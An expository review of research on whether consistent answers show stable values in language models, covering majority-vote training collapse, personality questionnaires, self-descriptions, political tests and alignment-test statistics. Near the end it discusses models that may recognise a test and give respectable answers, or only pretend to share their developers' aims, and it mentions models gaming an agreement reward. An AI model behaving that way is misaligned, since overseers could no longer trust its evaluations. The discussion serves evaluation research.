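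*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a majority vote goes wrong. Either a small sample missed the model's most common answer, which drawing more samples can fix, or that answer is itself wrong. Without outside information, training can't separate a strong wrong majority from a strong right one.

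Both good and bad outcomes occur in practice. The first row comes from Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, and the others from Wang and colleagues:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MATH-500 | 52.9 → 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AMC | 43.1 → 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, AMC | 22.0 → 33.6% |
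| Qwen2.5 3B, MMLU-Pro mathematics | 53.6 → 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU-Pro mathematics | 39.5 → 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 0.8% → collapse |

In the collapse on AIME 2025, agreement approached 1 while accuracy fell to zero. Starting accuracy alone doesn't predict the outcome. The 1.5B model improved on AMC, a mathematics competition, from a starting accuracy of 22.0 percent, but on MMLU-Pro it fell from 39.5 percent to 10.9 percent. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so that is close to what guessing would score. The model may have learned to choose the same letter every time, which would earn a perfect reward for agreement.

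Lin and colleagues followed individual problems during training. Across three models, the models got worse at 21.6 percent of problems, and only 0.7 percent went from unsolved to solved. Much of the gain in average accuracy came from problems that the model could already solve some of the time and learned to solve more reliably. For Qwen3 4B, 74.4 percent of problems were of this kind, so the votes mostly reinforced right answers, and the model got worse at only 0.8 percent of problems on MATH-500.

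Llama 3.2 3B got worse on 53.8 percent of the MATH-500 problems, although its average accuracy rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent. It must still have given right answers to some of the problems it got worse on, because the other 46.2 percent of problems could bring the average to at most 46.2 percent.

Lin and colleagues noticed that majority answers change often early in training and then settle, sometimes on wrong answers. Their modified method weakens updates while an answer is changing, gives some reward to common minority answers, and often skips problems where a once-disputed answer has become dominant. Llama's average accuracy over four benchmarks was 29.2 percent with this method, compared with 24.1 percent with ordinary voting. The method can reduce the damage from wrong majorities, but it can't identify them because it doesn't use correct answers.

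Training on votes can also make agreement useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it raised Qwen2.5 3B's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 from 6.9 to 16.7 percent. The score is an average over 32 answers per problem, yet 16.7 percent is exactly 5 of 30. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B ended at exactly 6 and 4 of 30. The trained models probably gave nearly the same answer to a problem every time, whether it was right or wrong. If so, a unanimous answer from Qwen2.5 3B is right only about 17 percent of the time, the same as its overall accuracy.

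## Consistency as evidence of stable values, character and alignment

Testers can check factual answers against a reference, so they can tell that a model is wrong even if it answers "Sydney" to every wording of the question about Australia's capital. They have no such reference for whether a model should agree that "the freer the market, the freer the people". For opinions, values and personality traits, they therefore rely much more on agreement between answers. They ask the same thing in many ways, and if the answer stays the same, they conclude that it reflects something about the model and not just the question.

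This reasoning is partly sound, because if a trivial change of wording turns "agree" into "disagree", the answers don't show a settled view. But a model can also give consistent answers for reasons unrelated to its values.

The Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, has 44 statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eight of them measure extraversion. Five describe an extravert ("is talkative") and three describe the opposite ("tends to be quiet"), so the scorer reverses those three ratings, turning a 4 into a 2. A model that answers 4 to everything gets (5 × 4 + 3 × 2)/8 = 3.25, which suggests a mildly extraverted character. It gets the same score under every wording and in every order, even though it has agreed that it is both talkative and quiet.

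### Personality questionnaires

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, tested how much such scores vary. Their test suite, PERSIST, uses the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 statements about manipulation, self-importance and callousness. It covers 29 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, whose sizes are unknown. Those of known size range from 1 billion parameters to 671 billion, the size of DeepSeek's models. The study used six models, including both Claude models, only in its tests of reasoning.

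The models rated one statement at a time in a single conversation, so their earlier answers remained visible. The researchers ran the questionnaires in 250 random orders. They also tried 100 paraphrases of each statement, which a Qwen 3 model wrote and two of the researchers checked. The temperature was 0, so nearly all the variation should come from order and wording.

For each statement, the team calculated the standard deviation of the ratings across runs. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. Inconsistency of that size could be trivial or serious. A model that answers 5 in nine runs out of ten and 4 in the tenth has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, but so does a model that nearly always answers 5 and completely reverses its answer to 1 about once in 180 runs.

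Tosato and colleagues warn that answers two or three standard deviations from the mean could appear as sudden and dangerous shifts in behavior. But with a standard deviation of 0.3, an answer three standard deviations from the mean is only 0.9 points away, less than one step on the scale. To judge the danger, we would need to know how often a model's answers move from one side of the scale to the other.

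Larger models varied less. They also gave more extreme and more flattering ratings, with higher agreeableness and lower narcissism than people usually report. Ratings near the end of a scale have little room to vary. If the mean rating is m, the largest possible standard deviation is:

√[(5 − m)(m − 1)]

On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation can be at most 2 when the mean is 3, but only 0.62 when the mean is 4.9. The researchers acknowledge that this limit may explain some of larger models' apparent stability.

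Paraphrasing added variation beyond that from reordering in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but had no significant effect across the 19 smaller ones. Showing models their earlier answers made the large ones more consistent and the small ones much less consistent. The large models' gain isn't clear evidence of character, because a model can become more consistent by matching what it has already written in the conversation.

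Reasoning generally made the ratings vary more. These runs used a temperature of 0.6, with and without reasoning, so the variation combines the effects of order and sampling. Reasoning also adds many tokens at which two runs can diverge. But most of the gpt-oss and Qwen 3 models became more certain of their final number. A model can give a 4 with near certainty after one chain of reasoning and a 2 with near certainty after another. Faghih and colleagues found that reasoning stabilized answers that a model could work out, but there is little to work out when rating an item such as "Has an active imagination".

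The team rewrote many of the statements to test whether the models varied because the originals make no sense for software. For example, "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". The ratings varied about as much as before, but some of the rewrites measure something different from the originals. "I have never gotten into trouble with the law" became "Upholding the law is vital for society", which someone who often breaks the law could agree with.

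In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic problem that these questionnaires were validated on people and can't be assumed to work for language models. They ask whether Big Five questionnaires describe models properly, capture differences between them and reflect the same underlying factors as in people. In people, talkativeness and assertiveness tend to go together, which is why a questionnaire can add them up as extraversion. If they don't go together in models, even a perfectly stable extraversion score has no clear meaning.

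### Self-descriptions

Prestes (2026), in *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs*, asked five small models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, 21 more direct questions about themselves, such as "Are you conscious?" and "Do you have a body?" Asking each model every question ten times produced 1,050 answers at temperature 0.7 and another 2,100 at temperatures 0.2 and 1.0. Prestes asked each question in a fresh conversation and with the same wording every time, so the study measures repeat agreement.

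Some of the answers contradicted each other. An earlier version of the study, Prestes (2025), quotes a 3-billion-parameter model called Hermes, which wrote "I am a robot. I have no feelings" in one run and "I am a human being" in another.

Prestes scored the answers in four ways:

- **Word overlap** compares the sequences of words in two answers.
- **Embedding similarity** is the mean cosine over all 45 pairs of answers to a question.
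- **Logical consistency** is the share of pairs that an entailment model did not label as contradictions.
- **Continuity** is the mean cosine between the first answer and each of the nine later ones.

Ten people then rated 80 pairs of answers for how consistently the model described itself. Their average ratings had the following rank correlations with the automatic scores:

| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
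|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.80 |
| Logical consistency | 0.71 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.08 |
| Word overlap | 0.07 |

An approximate 95 percent interval for the embedding result is −0.14 to 0.30, so embedding similarity was at best a weak guide here. Prestes deliberately included clear cases of consistency and inconsistency among the 80 pairs, so the entailment scores might do less well on a random sample.

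The measures also disagreed about particular models. Mistral 7B's answers had almost the same embedding similarity for questions about memory (0.72) as for questions about consciousness (0.68), but 13 percent of the answer pairs about memory were contradictory, compared with 44 percent of those about consciousness. When the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, StableLM Zephyr became less stable as measured by embedding similarity, which fell from 0.85 to 0.69, but more stable as measured by contradictions, which fell from 16 to 8 percent of pairs.

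Measures of logical consistency count unrelated answers as fully consistent. If a model introduces itself as Katie in one run and writes about protecting the planet in the next, the two answers don't contradict each other. Prestes notes that StableLM often changed persona even when its answers rarely contradicted each other.

Continuity adds almost no information beyond embedding similarity. The ten answers are independent draws, so their order doesn't matter, and continuity estimates the same average from nine pairs instead of all 45. The two scores never differ by more than 0.024 across the five models and three temperatures. To find out whether a model describes itself consistently over time, a tester would have to ask the question again within a long conversation.

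Even a perfectly consistent self-description would be hard to interpret. Developers often train models to say they are AI systems without feelings, and a model that has learned this reply will repeat it whether or not it has any insight into its own workings.

### Political and cultural opinions

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues studied a popular online test that places people on two scales, from left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. The test has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". Each has four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral choice.

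Most of the ten models tested avoided choosing. Three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and even the most compliant model picked one only 75.8 percent of the time. The researchers read 100 of the replies that didn't pick an option, and in 95 of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. Testers usually overcome this by pressing the model to choose, for example by adding that the user will lose their job if it doesn't. The researchers point out that a choice a model makes only under pressure is poor evidence of a view it would otherwise express.

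With such a command in place, they tried ten wordings of the request that introduced each statement, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B did so on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Each model's overall position moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020, but both models stayed on the libertarian left under all ten wordings.

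The researchers then replaced the multiple-choice format with requests for free text, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. On one statement, Mistral agreed under all ten multiple-choice wordings and disagreed under all ten free-text ones. Cross-prompt agreement measured in either format alone would have been perfect and would not have revealed this reversal.

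All 42 of these switches went from agreement to disagreement. If the change of format had brought out different political views, we would expect at least a few to go from disagreement to agreement. It seems more likely that the models tended to agree with statements in multiple-choice questions and to argue against them in essays. That pattern can look like a political shift. For GPT-3.5, two thirds of the changes on economic statements moved its score to the right.

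Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar problems in larger models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They asked 180 questions from international opinion surveys, sometimes reversing the order of the options and sometimes asking for the option's text instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Listing the options in reverse could therefore change which country a study finds a model most similar to.

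#### Choosing between lives

The same paper re-examines a claim by Mazeika and colleagues, who made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of 11 countries. The model again ranked some countries above others when it had four options, each favoring one of the two countries, but it chose "no preference" every time when they added that as a fifth option.

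Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced choices largely created the preferences they seemed to reveal. This is a good reason to doubt that GPT-4o has a strong ranking of nationalities. But the unanimous "no preference" answer doesn't prove that the model would treat people equally. Most developers would want that answer, and a model could learn to give it while keeping a slight bias. Such a bias might matter in a task with no neutral option, like deciding which of two hospitals gets the last shipment of a medicine.

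### Evidence for stable values

Other researchers have found more stability. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Rozado in which models' political leanings kept the same direction across different questionnaires. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca were nearly as stable as people on a personality questionnaire. It also reports that personality scores became more reliable as Google's Flan-PaLM models grew from 8 to 540 billion parameters. By contrast, *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports that models' scores varied a lot between repeated tests, were less stable than human scores and changed with the wording of the items.

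These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a general leaning can be stable when individual opinions are not. Suppose a model takes the left-wing side on 42 of 62 statements. A new wording moves eight of those answers to the right and five others to the left. Thirteen answers have changed, but the model still takes the left-wing side on 39 statements. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, as they do in average accuracy.

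Whether the model is consistent therefore depends on the claim. The claim that GPT-3.5 lands on the libertarian left of this test held across all ten wordings, while the claim that it thinks sex outside marriage is immoral did not hold across two. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims about a model's values to the setting of the test. They also suggest that models fall somewhere between a single stable character and a wide mixture of characters, with firm opinions on some statements and near-random ones on others.

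Stable answers about one value may also reveal little about others. Khan and colleagues grouped countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and attitudes to hierarchy, and tried to reproduce the groups from fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the results were close to chance. This happened with both human survey data and answers from models told to represent each country, so it isn't unique to language models.

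Newer models may be more consistent, but the evidence is limited. The five recent models in the moral judgment test mentioned earlier rarely changed their verdicts when researchers reworded the scenarios, but that test had only ten pairs. Even a model that gave the same verdict on both versions in all ten of a random set of pairs could still give different verdicts on up to 26 percent of similar pairs.

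### Rewording alignment tests

Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, for example by being honest or not flattering the user. Usually the model responds to a prompt and a second model scores the response. A tester can reword the prompt to see whether the phrasing affects the score, but the results are easy to misread if there are few runs.

Suppose a model flatters the user half the time, whatever the wording. The tester runs the original prompt 20 times and each of 26 rewordings four times. The difference between the original and a rewording then has a standard error of:

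√(0.25/20 + 0.25/4) ≈ 0.27

On average, a rewording that has no effect will therefore seem to change the rate of flattery by about 22 percentage points in either direction. To see how large a difference noise alone produces, the tester can treat four of the 20 original runs as though they came from a rewording and compare them with the other 16.

Testing many combinations produces more false positives. With 14 models, three alignment tests and 26 rewordings, there are 1,092 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 55 would look significant even if wording had no effect. An effect is more credible if the tester predicted it or it reappears with new prompts.

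The number of original prompts matters too. If a tester has only three, presenting them as hypothetical situations might increase flattery on all three. That would happen by chance one time in eight if each was equally likely to go up or down. A thousand more runs of the same three prompts would measure their effects more precisely but wouldn't show what happens with a fourth. Scores near the end of the scale are also a problem, because if a model is already honest in every original run, any change from rewording will make it look worse.

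Tosato and colleagues suggest that inconsistency may be a marker of misalignment, because ratings varied more when models were told to play certain harmful or disordered characters. Their detailed results give this little support. Ratings varied more when models played a person with schizophrenia, but a mental illness is a poor stand-in for misalignment. The antisocial character is a much better stand-in, and its ratings did not vary significantly more than the ordinary assistant's. A model could also express a harmful view with no variation, for example by strongly agreeing that "payback needs to be quick and nasty" in all 250 orders.

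### From answers to conduct

Paraphrasing a test question changes its wording but not its setting. In PERSIST, the conversation opens with "You are participating in a psychological evaluation" and the model must reply with a single digit. Suppose a model rejects the statement "I'll say anything to get what I want" under each of 100 random paraphrases. By the 3/n rule, fewer than about 3 percent of similar paraphrases would change its answer. But the test doesn't measure whether the model would hide a product's defects while working as a sales agent, where it might exchange dozens of messages, use software tools and have a sales target.

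A model may also recognize that it is being tested and respond differently than it would in ordinary use. Tosato and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, citing research on models' awareness of their situation and on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. They argue that a deceptive model would find it harder to keep its answers consistent across hundreds of question orders than to produce a good average. This might be true of an elaborate lie, but a model that simply gives the most respectable answer whenever it detects a questionnaire could easily be highly consistent. That behavior would explain the larger models' steady, flattering ratings as well as good character would.

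Evidence on whether models' self-reports match their behavior is mixed. Tosato and colleagues cite four studies that found a match, and one in which Sühr and colleagues dispute whether human personality tests are valid for models at all.

Khan and colleagues came closer to testing conduct by giving models a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters to make 600 pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and five models rated the applicants. The models' preferences depended on details of the task. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results for three of the six cultural dimensions. Changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach also significantly changed the results for three dimensions, though not all the same ones.

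Some of these changes might be sensible, because a career coach may look for different things in a letter than an employer does. The task is also still a rating exercise with no consequences for anyone. Khan and colleagues didn't check whether a model that endorsed, say, individualism in a survey also favored individualist applicants.

*Stable Personas* (2026) compares models' ratings of themselves with observers' ratings of their behavior in the same conversations. The models played assigned characters of varying intensity. Between the sixth and eighteenth turns, the self-ratings of the most intense characters rose by only 0.2 points on average, while observers' ratings of them fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the character. A tester who relied on the self-ratings would therefore have wrongly concluded that the characters were stable. The models' default character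 might be more stable than these assigned ones.
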